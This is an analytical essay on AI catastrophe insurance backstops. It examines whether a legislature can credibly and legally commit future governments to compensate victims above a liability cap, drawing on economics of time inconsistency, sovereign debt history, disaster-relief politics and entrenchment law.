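# Can a legislature bind future governments to pay the victims of an AI catastrophe?

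## What the promise is and what it would take to believe it

A government backstop is a promise by the state to cover losses above what private parties and their insurers pay. The United States has backstops for nuclear accidents and for terrorism, and since at least 2024 researchers have proposed one for catastrophes that AI might cause. In the usual version, AI developers and their insurers would pay up to some limit and the federal government would compensate victims for the rest. A later legislature, perhaps elected many years after the promise was made, would have to find the money.

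The current form of the idea comes from two 2026 proposals. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July report with contributors from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) sorted AI losses by who could bear them. Catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without overwhelming them. What they call societal-scale risks would cause direct losses of hundreds of billions or more, for example through a collapse of critical infrastructure or a biological attack planned with AI. For these risks they sketch several layers of cover. Ordinary insurers would provide the first layer. AI companies would add a mutual, an insurer that they own jointly and through which they cover one another, and catastrophe bonds might pass some of the risk to investors. The government would cover the excess and could require safety measures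 or premiums in return. They call this a preliminary discussion and leave the full design to a later paper.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a September paper by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, urges Congress to prepare a layered federal backstop but introduce it in stages. The proposal responds to how little private cover exists. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, specialist AI policies cover at most about $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly has roughly $300 million of cover in all. Under Allen's plan, federal money would cover only losses beyond what industry capital can pay, so that developers keep a financial stake in preventing the disaster. He also wants loss data collected first,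 because a backstop without it would be "authorized in the dark", and a statute that defines in advance which kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be, and which official certifies the event.

Both proposals are modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the American law on nuclear accidents. Trout and colleagues describe its layers: private insurance covers roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government pays last. CSIS says the July report proposes similar layers for AI, at $500 million and the low tens of billions. In the July report, however, the $500 million figure refers to the nuclear scheme, and the proportions of the AI layers are only illustrative. Nobody has yet settled how large the private layers for AI should be, so nobody knows where the government's share would begin.

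That starting point usually coincides with a liability cap, a legal limit on the total that those responsible for an accident must pay. Nuclear power has had caps from the start. According to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the general view in the 1950s was that a commercial industry could not exist until utilities and reactor suppliers had limits on their liability. For large reactors, the cap now equals the financial protection that the law requires, so the operators' liability ends where the private layers run out. Victims lose the right to collect damages above the cap from the company, and they get the backstop in exchange. The right they give up is worth little if the disaster would bankrupt the company anyway, but it may be worth a great deal if the company is one of the richest in the world.

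Congress has not struck this bargain for AI, and in the autumn of 2026 American politicians were still arguing over who should be liable. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred existing liability law to new rules, but that legal experts doubted existing law was strong enough and found few precedents for dividing liability between the developer of an AI agent and the business that deploys it. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, described Democratic Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. If such a bill passes, developers will have more reason to ask for a cap on their liability, and Congress will have to decide what to offer victims for losses above the cap.

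The government's promise, which forms the top layer of compensation, will differ in kind from the layers below. An insurer has taken a premium and signed a contract, and the policyholder can sue to enforce it. A reactor operator must join the industry plan as a condition of its licence. The top layer has no premium fund of its own and, if Congress adopts the simplest wording, no contract. Its money would come from taxes or borrowing that legislators approve after the disaster, when the developers already have their liability cap.

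### An invented test case

Later sections will return to the following fictional case. In 2027 Congress passes a statute that caps AI developers' total liability for any one incident at $30 billion. The statute also pledges that Congress "will" compensate victims for valid claims above the cap. (The wording is modeled on the Price-Anderson pledge for nuclear accidents, in the U.S. Code section *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, but is more direct.) In 2034 a failure in a widely used AI model causes $300 billion of valid claims. Developers, their insurers and an industry pool pay their $30 billion. The other $270 billion depends on the pledge.

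The sizes of the cap and the loss follow the July report's thresholds. The cap is near the limit of what private markets can bear, and the loss is well beyond that limit. Real victims would face disputes over the cause of the disaster and the validity of their claims, but this example leaves those out to test only the promise itself.

Seven years is a short time for an insurance scheme, but it is long enough for control of Congress to change. By the start of 2034, Americans will have elected a new House three times and a president twice, and will have voted on every seat in the Senate. Some of the people who wrote the promise in 2027 may still be in Congress, but not necessarily in the majority.

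### How public money moves

Two more steps must follow the 2027 statute before a victim receives any money, and the process can stop at either one.

A statute, meaning a law passed by Congress, can create a programme and set rules for who qualifies without providing any money. The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses the budget for Congress, separates authorization acts, which establish programmes, from appropriation acts, which fund them. Some authorization acts also provide funding, but many include only the phrase "authorized to be appropriated", which leaves the funding to a later law.

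An obligation is a government's legal duty to pay, even if the payment is not yet due and no money has been set aside for it. Signing a contract creates one. In its glossary, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, also counts a legal duty that could become a liability through someone else's actions, if those actions are beyond the government's control (GAO 2005).

An appropriation is a law that permits payments from the Treasury for a stated purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* explains that the Constitution forbids any payment from the Treasury without one. Under the U.S. Code, a law counts as an appropriation only if it "specifically states that an appropriation is made", so a sympathetic official cannot infer one from generous language. Most appropriations are annual, but a standing appropriation continues from year to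 year without a new vote, sometimes with no limit on the amount.

Payment, which budget officials call an outlay, happens when the Treasury actually sends the money.

These steps happen separately in ordinary government business. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Budget Authority* (2022) describes contract authority, which lets agencies sign binding contracts, for highways and airports among other things, before Congress appropriates the money to honour them. Veterans' disability compensation works similarly on a larger scale. The law requires the government to pay eligible veterans, but Congress votes the funds every year.

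To encourage companies to supply emergency drugs and vaccines, Congress shielded them from most lawsuits and let injured people claim on a special fund instead. The Congressional Research Service (2008) noted that people could accept payment from the fund "if Congress appropriates money" for it. The compensation therefore depended on a further vote, while the limit on lawsuits did not.

In the test case, the only step certain to have happened by 2034 is the first, the enactment of the 2027 statute. Lawyers can argue over whether "will compensate" created an obligation or merely announced an intention. The statute clearly makes no appropriation, because it does not state that it makes one.

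### Three meanings of "binding"

The question of whether the Congress of 2027 has bound the Congress of 2034 may mean any of three things, and people easily mistake a confident answer to one for an answer to the others.

*May a later legislature repeal the promise?* This question concerns Congress's legal power to change its mind. It matters less than it first appears to, because Congress can avoid paying without repealing anything. It can leave the pledge in the statute book and decline to vote the money, so even a promise that no one could repeal might go unpaid.

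Whether a victim can win in court depends on the wording of the promise and on whether the government has agreed to be sued over this kind of claim. A victim who wins has something much better than a pledge, because a judge has declared that the government owes a specific sum. But the judgment, like the pledge, can be paid only from an appropriation, either an existing one or a new one that Congress would have to pass.

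*Will Congress vote the money?* This is a prediction about politics, and the answer can be yes even when the law gives victims nothing. In 2020 Congress responded to the coronavirus pandemic with four supplemental appropriation laws, which included financial help for individuals and businesses. It needed no earlier pledge to those recipients. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024), a proposal for AI insurance, argues more generally that governments cannot credibly commit to refusing relief to the victims of a major disaster, so they already carry the risk whether or not a statute acknowledges it.

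That is probably right as far as it goes. But if some federal relief would arrive in 2034 anyway, the pledge is useful only if it makes the payment larger, faster or more certain. Emergency relief may cover temporary housing and a few months' income. A government unable to refuse that relief could still refuse most of the compensation for $270 billion of losses.

For a victim, the question about money comes before the questions about repeal and lawsuits. Those matter to the extent that they change how much the victim is paid and when.

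### Credibility as a number

Credibility, in this sense, is how much of the promised money victims can reasonably expect, allowing for refusal, part payment and delay. Each of the three gets a factor:

credibility = probability of payment × share paid × discount for delay

The probability is the chance that Congress pays anything under the pledge. The share is the fraction of the promised sum that victims receive if Congress pays. The discount accounts for the delay, because a dollar in several years is worth less than a dollar now. At an interest rate *r*, a dollar that arrives after *t* years is worth 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* dollars now.

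Suppose a victim in the test case puts the chance of payment at 80 percent, expects 60 cents on the dollar if payment comes, and expects to wait eight years. At 3 percent interest, the discount factor is 1/1.03⁸, or about 0.79, so each promised dollar is worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.79, or about 38 cents. The full $270 billion promise is therefore worth about $102 billion. With the $30 billion from the private layers, the victims can expect about 44 cents for each dollar they have lost.

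These inputs are made up, but the wait is realistic. CSIS cites the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which involved $1.4 billion and the meaning of an "act of war" exclusion. The dispute was not settled until January 2024, even though the parties had a written contract.

In the example, partial payment lowers the promise's value the most. Making payment certain, with the other two factors unchanged, would raise the value of a promised dollar from 38 cents to 47. Making payment immediate instead would raise it to 48, and making payment in full would raise it to 63, even with the eight-year wait and the one-in-five risk of getting nothing. A legal device that guarantees victims some payment may therefore be worth less to them than one that protects the amount.

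The choice of discount rate can matter as much as any of this. Three percent might suit a pension fund, but a family that has lost its house and borrows at 10 percent should discount at 10 percent, which makes the same promise worth 22 cents to them. Interest on late claims would restore some of the lost value, if the statute provided for it.

The 38-cent average also conceals the risk to victims in the example, who have a four-in-five chance of a payment worth 47 cents in present value and otherwise receive nothing. The formula measures the government's willingness to pay and leaves out whether it could raise $270 billion in 2034. The factors are also likely to be correlated, since a Congress reluctant to pay at all has reason to pay late and only in part.

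## Time inconsistency: why a government may not want to keep its promise

A legislature can promise compensation in good faith, later face exactly the situation it planned for, have the money to pay, and still prefer not to. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the policy that was best to announce is no longer the one the government prefers when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the idea its standard form. The paper's main subject was inflation, but it also used flood plains and patents as examples, and both bear on disaster compensation.

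Suppose society would be best off if nobody built houses in a certain flood plain. If people were sure the government would never build dams and levees there, they would live elsewhere. But they can predict that once the houses exist, officials will protect them because doing so will be worth the expense. So people build houses, and the Army Corps of Engineers then builds levees. The best policy is to announce that there will be no protection, but it fails because nobody believes the announcement.

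The promise of a patent monopoly encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, the government is tempted to withdraw the patent because the public would gain if everyone could copy the product. A pledge to pay AI victims creates a similar temptation. In 2027, the pledge helps make the liability cap acceptable. By 2034, developers have built their systems under the cap, and paying victims can't change what the pledge encouraged people to do. The legislators of 2034 then have only to weigh the cost of paying against the value they place on relief.

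Kydland and Prescott define a policy as consistent if the government's choice in each period is the best one available, taking as given what people have already done and assuming that it will choose in the same way later. Take two periods. Let S be social welfare, x₁ and x₂ the decisions of private people, and π₁ and π₂ those of the government. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people respond to policy. People look ahead, so x₁ depends partly on the π₂ they expect. When period 2 arrives, x₁ is fixed, and the government chooses π₂ so that

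∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

A government that could fix π₂ in advance would add one more term to the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁]

This term measures how people change their earlier decisions in response to the policy they expect later, and what those changes are worth. Unless it is zero, the best policy to announce differs from the best policy to carry out.

Time inconsistency arises in Kydland and Prescott's account even though policymakers consider the whole future, because nothing makes them weigh how their choice affects the decisions people made earlier in expectation of it. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it arises even without a conflict of interest, in a society of identical households with identical tastes. Real legislatures also have elections and parties, so those in power when payment is due in 2034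 may never have supported the promise.

Other reasons for not paying can be hard for outsiders to tell apart from unwillingness. The Congress of 2027 might have made the promise without intending that anyone should pay. Circumstances might have changed, for example because of an unforeseen war. Or the government might be unable to pay. Trout notes that governments, like companies, are "judgment-proof" against existential risks, meaning no one could collect from them afterwards. A government that is merely unwilling will usually prefer to blame changed circumstances or lack of money, and victims may be unable to check.

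### When a legislature pays

A simple model shows what could change the decision. After the disaster, the legislature compares the cost of paying, C, with what it gains by paying. R is the political value of relief, including the gratitude of victims and the sympathy of other voters. K is the reputation that payment saves. L is the legal cost it avoids, such as judgments and interest that courts would impose after a refusal. The legislature pays if

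R + K + L ≥ C

All quantities are in billions of dollars, and each gain is the most that legislators would spend to obtain it. The time inconsistency arises because the inequality does not include the benefits that the pledge brought in 2027.

In the test case, C is 270. Suppose that R is 150 and K is 40. Together they come to 190, which is less than C, so the legislature refuses. If refusal also carries a legal cost of 100, the total is 290 and the legislature pays. The legal cost only has to exceed the $80 billion difference between C and the combined political and reputational costs of refusing.

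So far the legislature has had to pay everything or nothing. Real legislatures can choose an amount, and they probably value the first dollars of relief most. Suppose that $60 billion would cover temporary housing, hospital bills and lost wages, and that legislators value this at $90 billion. The other $210 billion would cover the rest of the victims' losses, but legislators value it at only $60 billion. Suppose too that paying less than the full amount saves none of the reputation and avoids none of the legal cost.

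| Billions of dollars | Pay nothing | Pay 60 | Pay 270 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political value of relief | 0 | 90 | 150 |
| Reputation saved | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Cost of paying | 0 | 60 | 270 |
| Net gain with no legal cost | 0 | +30 | −80 |
| Net gain with a legal cost of 100 | 0 | +30 | +20 |

The legal cost of 100 makes full payment better than refusal, but it would have to exceed 110 to make full payment better than part payment. If part payment also reduces the reputational damage and the legal cost in proportion to the share paid, the threshold rises to about 153. With these invented numbers, victims receive 22 cents for each promised dollar, and a legislator who voted for the package can truthfully claim to have helped them.

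History gives some support to the middle outcome. Grossman and Van Huyck observe in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* that sovereign defaults are usually partial and happen in bad times, and that lenders soon forgive the states involved. They explain this by distinguishing excusable default, which lenders implicitly expected in such conditions, from outright repudiation. An AI catastrophe that caused $300 billion of losses might well cause a recession too, and a government that paid only a fraction of what it had promised could present the shortfall as excusable.

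### Why states repay lenders

Governments often do keep expensive promises, most visibly to their lenders. In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* (1989), Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff give three reasons, apart from a sense of moral obligation, why a country repays foreign debt: lenders may be able to seize collateral, they may be able to impose sanctions, and repayment may make it easier to borrow again.

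Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz argued in 1981 that concern for its reputation can lead a government to repay its debts. They considered a poor country whose creditors have no legal means of collecting. It repays anyway, because a default could shut it out of international lending, and it will need loans again when harvests fail or export prices drop.

Bulow and Rogoff (1988), in *Sovereign Debt*, argued that a country's reputation for repaying is not enough to get it loans. Lenders will let the debt grow only to some share of the country's expected future income. At that limit, the country can stop repaying and use the money to buy insurance abroad that pays out in bad years. Because the country pays in advance and foreign courts enforce the contract, nobody has to trust the country. The insurance costs no more than repayment in the first year and less in every later year, and it gives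 at least as much protection. Lenders can foresee this, so they will not lend unless they also have a direct threat, such as seizing the country's assets or obstructing its trade.

The proof concerns a small country that faces competing investors and can hold assets abroad, so it does not apply directly to the United States, but its logic is still useful here. The threat of losing a relationship deters a government only if the government cannot get the same benefits from someone else. Bulow and Rogoff accept that default may damage a country's standing in areas other than lending, for example by starting a trade war, but in that case the country can borrow only as much as that damage would cost it.

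North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, also doubted that reputation is enough, and their reason applies better to disasters. A ruler fighting for survival cares little about future loans, so reputation constrains a ruler least in a crisis, when the ruler most wants the money. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. At the end of the year he paid the interest but kept the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. He then paid them nothing until 1628.

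North and Weingast argued that rulers need constraints, and that England acquired them after the Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Crown could no longer dismiss judges at will or change the terms of a loan without Parliament, which represented wealth holders. For each new long-term loan, Parliament earmarked a tax to pay the interest, which left the king less discretion from year to year. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent in the 1730s.

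Scholars dispute how much of this the constitution explains. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, which shares its main title with North and Weingast's paper, Sussman and Yafeh found that the risk premium on British debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688, and that interest rates moved with wars and political instability. In *Sovereign credibility and public revenue*, the political scientist Gary Cox defends the view that the constitution mattered, but he lists rival explanations for the eventual fall in rates, including military victory, lobbying by creditors and a stable majority party that favoured them. The last two suggest that creditors benefit from having support in the legislature.

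### What victims lack

Disaster victims hold no collateral, and the government does not plan to borrow from them. They can punish a broken promise only by voting or suing. They also cannot refuse in advance to deal with the government, as a lender can, because in 2027 nobody knows who they will be.

The Treasury will need to borrow again, but an investor who sees Congress ignore an unfunded pledge to AI victims learns rather little about whether the government will repay its bonds. Cox argues that a state's ability to commit itself varies from promise to promise, so some promises can bind the government of the day while others do not. The developers, whose investment the 2027 statute was partly meant to encourage, would still have their liability cap. The broken pledge would matter more to people deciding whether to accept a cap for the next dangerous industry, but they are scattered and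 have no obvious way to punish Congress for it.

The institutional argument transfers even less well, because giving more bodies a veto protects a funded promise but makes an unfunded one less safe. The taxes earmarked for English creditors kept coming in unless several bodies agreed to a change, so a default needed their agreement. The AI pledge comes with no money, so victims are paid only if the House and the Senate agree and the president also agrees or Congress overrides a veto.

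Wording matters too. In Cox's account, the value of a sovereign promise is

E(V) = P · E(Vr) + (1 − P) · E(VM)

Here P is the probability that the later government cannot revise the promise unilaterally, E(Vr) is what holders expect to receive if it cannot, and E(VM) is what they expect if it can. Suppose a Congress free to revise its pledge would pay AI victims $60 billion. If the pledge is so vague that $60 billion would satisfy its terms, E(Vr) and E(VM) are equal, and making the pledge impossible to revise does not increase what victims can expect. Cox notes that English investors therefore wanted the state to set aside specific revenues for them, in sufficient amounts and with priority over other claims.

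### The opposite failure

In Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, the government cannot help paying. The economist James Buchanan named this kind of problem the Samaritan's dilemma in 1975. A Samaritan who always helps gives others a reason to rely on help. Sometimes the Samaritan would do better to refuse, but that requires what ProMarket, an economics publication, calls "strategic courage" in its account of Buchanan's essay. Buchanan doubted that modern societies had this courage, and wrote that "we may be simply too compassionate for our well-being" (quoted in Sescon, *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*).

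*Altruism, the Samaritan's Dilemma, and Government Transfer Policy* (Coate 1995) models a version of this problem with rich altruists and poor people who face a possible loss. If the government gives the poor money, they may skip insurance and rely on charity if the loss occurs. Coate proposes giving them insurance instead. The altruists would have paid anyway, and paying for insurance does less harm to people's incentives.

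Trout's argument that governments cannot credibly refuse relief also applies to economic sectors too important to fail. With AI, the expectation of relief mainly gives developers a reason to take too little care, since someone harmed by another company's AI model could have done little to prevent it. Trout would therefore charge developers in advance for the government's cover, at a price that reflects the risk. The nuclear programme did this only crudely, multiplying a reactor's maximum power by a fixed amount to set the indemnity fee, so an operator who ran the plant more safely paid the same. Trout's point about critical sectors also implies that governments may find it harder to refuse to rescue companies than to refuse to help victims.

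In the model, the pressure to help would lead legislators to pay only part of what the pledge requires. They value each dollar of the first $60 billion at $1.50 and would spend it without any pledge, but they value each dollar of the next $210 billion at only about 29 cents. After the 2005 hurricanes, according to Michel-Kerjan and Volkman Wise, American taxpayers paid $89 billion in relief (in 2010 prices), more than private insurers paid for wind damage and the federal flood programme paid for flood damage combined. A government may therefore be willing to spend a great deal, but that sum is still only about a third of what the pledge would require in the test case.

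### What voters reward

The political value of relief depends partly on the votes it wins, which researchers have measured for natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared relief spending with results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, using data from nearly every US county. They controlled for disaster damage, the previous vote, lasting differences between counties and national swings in each election. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. They estimated that each additional vote cost about $27,000 in relief.

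The gain came only from direct payments to individuals. Relief for collective purposes, such as grants to local governments for clearing debris, had no detectable effect. Spending on preparedness had none either, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of future damage. Politics also seems to have affected who received the money. A county received 1.8 percent more relief for each additional point of support it had given the president's party at the previous election. Healy and Malhotra also cite Jowei Chen's estimate that, in Florida after the 2004 hurricanes, a vote cost about $7,000 in relief in Republican precincts, while relief won no votes in Democratic ones.

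Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters care only about relief. In national surveys, one of them with 2,932 American adults, they found that a large majority preferred prevention and rewarded hypothetical candidates more for it. They suspect that voters simply hear less about prevention. But they also cite several later studies confirming that relief wins votes, and research showing that state legislators overestimate how much their constituents care about relief compared with prevention. That mistake would help victims after a disaster, since legislators act on what they believe voters want.

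These results make some payment likely, but they don't show that full payment is likely. Federal relief rose from 11 to 59 cents per dollar of disaster damage between the 1988 and 2004 elections, so even the most generous period left a large gap. In Healy and Malhotra's equation, each extra dollar of relief also gains the president's party fewer votes than the last. Extended to $60 billion spread evenly over about 340 million Americans, the equation gives the party a little over 2.3 percentage points, and the remaining $210 billion adds less than 0.7. This extrapolation goes far beyond their data, in which $10 per person was already unusually high, and the diminishing returns come partly from their choice to use logarithms. Still, if returns do diminish this way, a legislature would have a reason to stop before paying victims in full.

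The reward in these elections went to the president's party. If the opposition controls the House in 2034, approving the money would help its rival. An AI disaster would also have an identifiable culprit, unlike a hurricane. Some voters would surely ask why taxpayers should pay $270 billion for the failure of a rich company's product, and few legislators would want to answer that Congress had capped the company's liability.

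### Who is likely to go short

Congress's willingness to pay depends less on the size of the loss than on how it is distributed. Suppose the $270 billion consists of $1 million losses to 270,000 families in a few cities. Television crews can film these families, their representatives can speak for them, and payments would go directly to individuals. Congress would almost certainly help them quickly, perhaps too generously in areas that support the president, but it would be much less likely to pay each family the full $1 million.

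If the same sum is spread over 100 million households that lose $2,700 on average, Congress might send everyone a cheque, as it did in 2020. Equal cheques are easier to issue than compensation for each household's loss, but households with unusually large losses would recover the smallest share of them. Many recipients would also be paying for their own relief through taxes.

The government's more likely failure is refusing to pay when the claimants are businesses, local governments, and insurers seeking to recover what they have already paid out. These claimants may hold a large part of the valid claims, but Healy and Malhotra found no electoral reward for collective relief, and paying an insurance company is unlikely to win votes. A business has a better chance of being paid if its collapse would endanger everyone else. Foreign victims, if the statute covers them, cannot vote, so the government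 has less electoral reason to pay them.

Victims also find it harder to get paid as time passes. Someone who falls ill in 2039 from a biological attack in 2034 would be asking yet another Congress to pay, five years after the disaster left the news.

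## Whether one legislature can legally bind the next

In the model above, a legal cost of $100 billion made full payment better than refusal. A Congress that wanted to escape that cost in 2034 could try to repeal the pledge first. Most lawyers in Britain and the United States would say that nothing the Congress of 2027 wrote could prevent the repeal. Entrenchment is a legislature's attempt to make its law harder for a later legislature to repeal than ordinary law.

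### The argument from equal power

The usual argument against entrenchment runs as follows:

1. Each legislature holds all the lawmaking power that the constitution gives to legislatures.
2. That power includes the power to repeal any statute, whoever passed it.
3. If a statute could forbid its own repeal, the legislature that passed it would have more power than its successors.
4. Therefore no statute can protect itself from repeal.

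William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, argued that one Parliament cannot bind the next because Parliament acknowledges no superior on earth, and an earlier Parliament whose laws bound the present one would be such a superior. A. V. Dicey, whose 1885 textbook made parliamentary sovereignty the central doctrine of British constitutional law, held that there is no law Parliament cannot change. But Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, point out that Dicey had to explain away some apparent exceptions. Parliament had written the statutes uniting England with Scotland and Ireland as if they were permanent, and by Dicey's own account it did not disregard them until the mid- to late nineteenth century, which means it observed them for longer than many constitutions have lasted.

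The leading British decision concerns compensation. A 1919 statute set out what public bodies had to pay when they took land compulsorily, and declared that inconsistent provisions in other statutes would have no effect. The Housing Act 1925 was less generous to owners of slum property. In *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934), a property company argued that the 1919 terms still applied. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Maugham held that Parliament cannot bind even the form of later legislation, so a statute that contradicts an earlier one replaces it without having to repeal it openly. British judges have since made an exception for a few statutes of constitutional importance, but a compensation scheme is unlikely to be among them.

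If Parliament can make any law at all, perhaps it can make one that limits future Parliaments. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), distinguished "continuing" omnipotence, which every Parliament has afresh, from "self-embracing" omnipotence, which a Parliament could use once to reduce the power of all later ones. Both are coherent, so logic alone does not settle which kind a Parliament has. Hart thought that Britain had the continuing kind because its courts and officials accepted it, which means they could come to accept something else.

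### What a repeal cannot undo

Congress has never been sovereign in Dicey's sense, because the Constitution limits its power, but American judges still adopted the argument that one legislature cannot bind the next. They also recognized a limit to that argument early, in a dispute over land in Georgia. In 1795 the Georgia legislature sold about 35 million acres of western land to speculators who had bribed many of its members. A newly elected legislature cancelled the sale the next year, but by then other people had bought some of the land in good faith.

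In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the U.S. Supreme Court let those buyers keep the land. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that one legislature cannot abridge the powers of the next, at least for general legislation. But "if an act be done under a law," he wrote, a later legislature cannot undo it. Georgia could repeal the statute that authorised the sale, but the repeal would not undo the sale. Marshall relied partly on general principles and partly on the Constitution's Contracts Clause, which forbids states to impair the obligation of contracts. He reasoned that a grant is a contract already performed, and that it implies a promise not to take back what was granted. Justice William Johnson agreed that a state cannot revoke its grants, but his reason was that a state can permanently give up its property, though not its power to govern.

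The Contracts Clause restrains only the states, but Congress faces other limits, chiefly the rule that it may not take private property without just compensation.

Courts usually accept the argument from equal power when nobody has acquired property. Ohio's legislature once "permanently established" a county seat in the town of Canfield and later moved it. The Supreme Court allowed the move in 1879 because all legislatures stand on "a footing of perfect equality" (Levinson and Sachs, 2015, *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*).

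In the test case, money that victims had already received would be theirs, much as the Georgia land belonged to its buyers. The 2027 pledge looks more like general legislation, since the government gives nobody anything on the day it passes. So does the liability cap, which a later Congress could raise or abolish for future incidents. The question is harder after the disaster, when victims have suffered the losses that the pledge describes but have not been paid. Whether they then have a right to payment depends on how closely the pledge resembles a government contract or debt, which Congress cannot cancel as freely as it can repeal a programme.

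Federal law offers some protection against a quiet repeal. Under a general provision of the U.S. Code, repealing a statute does not extinguish a liability already incurred under it unless the repealing act expressly says so. Posner and Vermeule call such rules partial entrenchment, since a bare majority can overcome them but has to do so openly. But Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 2005 that a similar requirement could not bind a later Congress. The provision would help AI victims only if the pledge had created a liability. If it had, the Congress of 2034 would have to vote on the record to cancel what the government owed them, and some members who would happily let the matter drop might not want to do that.

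### The case for allowing entrenchment

Posner and Vermeule would go much further and discard the rule against entrenchment. In their example, a statute bans bicycles from a park and adds that only a two-thirds majority can lift the ban. A later simple majority could repeal the two-thirds rule first and the ban second, so the two-thirds rule must also apply to its own repeal. They see nothing incoherent in such a rule, and they find no clause of the Constitution that forbids it. They reply to the argument from equal power that a rule allowing every legislature to bind its successors would also treat all legislatures equally.

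They also compare entrenchment with methods of controlling the future that everyone accepts. One is the sunset clause, which makes a statute expire on a fixed date whether or not the legislature of that time wants to keep it. This comparison is rather weak, because a simple majority can pass the expired law again the next day. Another method is to make a policy expensive to reverse. A legislature that wanted to keep cyclists out of the park could replace its concrete paths with gravel, and a later majority that wanted them back would have to pay for new paths. This comparison is harder to answer, because it is unclear why a legislature may make a change of policy expensive but not procedurally difficult.

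The first benefit they list is the ability to make believable commitments. A lender might charge a government less interest if repudiating the debt required a supermajority. Likewise, a pledge to pay AI victims should be worth more to the public if a bare majority could not repeal it, so the public would get more in return for giving up claims above the cap.

One critique, Sterk's *Retrenchment on Entrenchment* (2003), contends that Posner and Vermeule's argument is legally and normatively incoherent because it takes no position on whether courts should enforce entrenched statutes. This is a large omission for victims awaiting payment, because if courts will not enforce the two-thirds rule, it works only as long as legislators choose to respect it. Posner and Vermeule's best example of such respect was the Senate rule that requires 60 votes to end debate, which the Senate had also protected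 against easy amendment. In 2013, however, a simple majority of senators set that threshold aside for most nominations, and in 2017 another did so for Supreme Court nominations. The rule survived for ordinary legislation, but both parties had shown that a determined majority could override it.

Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, worry about who would use the power to entrench laws. They imagine a narrow majority that abolishes the death penalty, knows that angry voters will replace it, and entrenches the abolition before it leaves office. They also argue that later legislatures know more than earlier ones. Posner and Vermeule respond to the first objection that a reckless majority can already give away the treasury or abolish the army. The second objection is stronger for AI, because a statute written in 2027 might describe the wrong kind of failure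 entirely. Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, adds that entrenchment encourages minor changes to a law even when it is outdated and needs a major one.

Even if the courts enforced a two-thirds rule for the AI pledge, Congress could pay less without changing the pledge itself. It could narrow the definition of a valid claim, cut the staff who assess claims, or tax the payments heavily. Posner and Vermeule discuss similar ways around a ban on bicycles in a park, such as ordering the police to ignore cyclists, and reply that courts deal with evasion all the time. That reply may be sufficient for the bicycle ban, which stays in force without another vote, but Congress would have to vote again to fund the pledge.

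### Political locks

Some laws survive for decades with no legal protection from repeal. Levinson and Sachs call this functional entrenchment, as opposed to formal entrenchment, which works through rules about voting and repeal. Their main example is Social Security, the American public pension programme. Before it existed, older Americans were not very active or powerful in politics. The programme gave them money and a shared interest in defending it, and they became one of the strongest lobbies in the country. President Franklin Roosevelt had intended something like this, saying that "no damn politician" could ever scrap his programme.

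Levinson and Sachs find it odd that courts and scholars condemn formal entrenchment but largely ignore functional entrenchment, since a politician can use either to keep a policy in place. They consider two possible explanations, that formal entrenchment is more harmful or that it is easier to identify, and are not fully persuaded by either. They also note that legal barriers need political support to work, a point James Madison made when he dismissed constitutional limits written only on paper as "parchment barriers".

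The AI statute would also create political resistance to repeal, but that resistance would probably protect the liability cap rather than the pledge to pay victims. Developers would benefit from the cap from the day it passed, and they are few, rich and well organised. The future victims could not organise before 2034. If budgets became tight in 2031, Congress would hear from lobbyists defending the cap and from almost nobody defending the pledge.

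### The objection from democracy

Even if a legislature could bind its successors, it might be wrong to do so. Thomas Jefferson gave the classic statement of this view in a letter to Madison on 6 September 1789. He wrote that the earth "belongs in usufruct to the living", who may use it but may not burden later generations with debts. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in a little under 19 years. A debt that ran longer would fall mostly on people who had never agreed to it, so he argued that no generation should borrow more than it could repay in that time. He thought laws and constitutions should also expire after 19 years. He considered the power of repeal an inadequate substitute, because factions and corrupt or unrepresentative assemblies could prevent a majority from using it.

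Madison replied in February 1790 that some debts are taken on for things that later generations need, such as defence in war. He also argued that if laws expired on a schedule, people would fight over property each time the date approached. Posner and Vermeule take him to have accepted entrenched statutes as well, because he mentions a class of laws that a legislature cannot revoke. But Madison described these as laws containing stipulations, a description that fits contracts and grants at least as well as it fits entrenched statutes.

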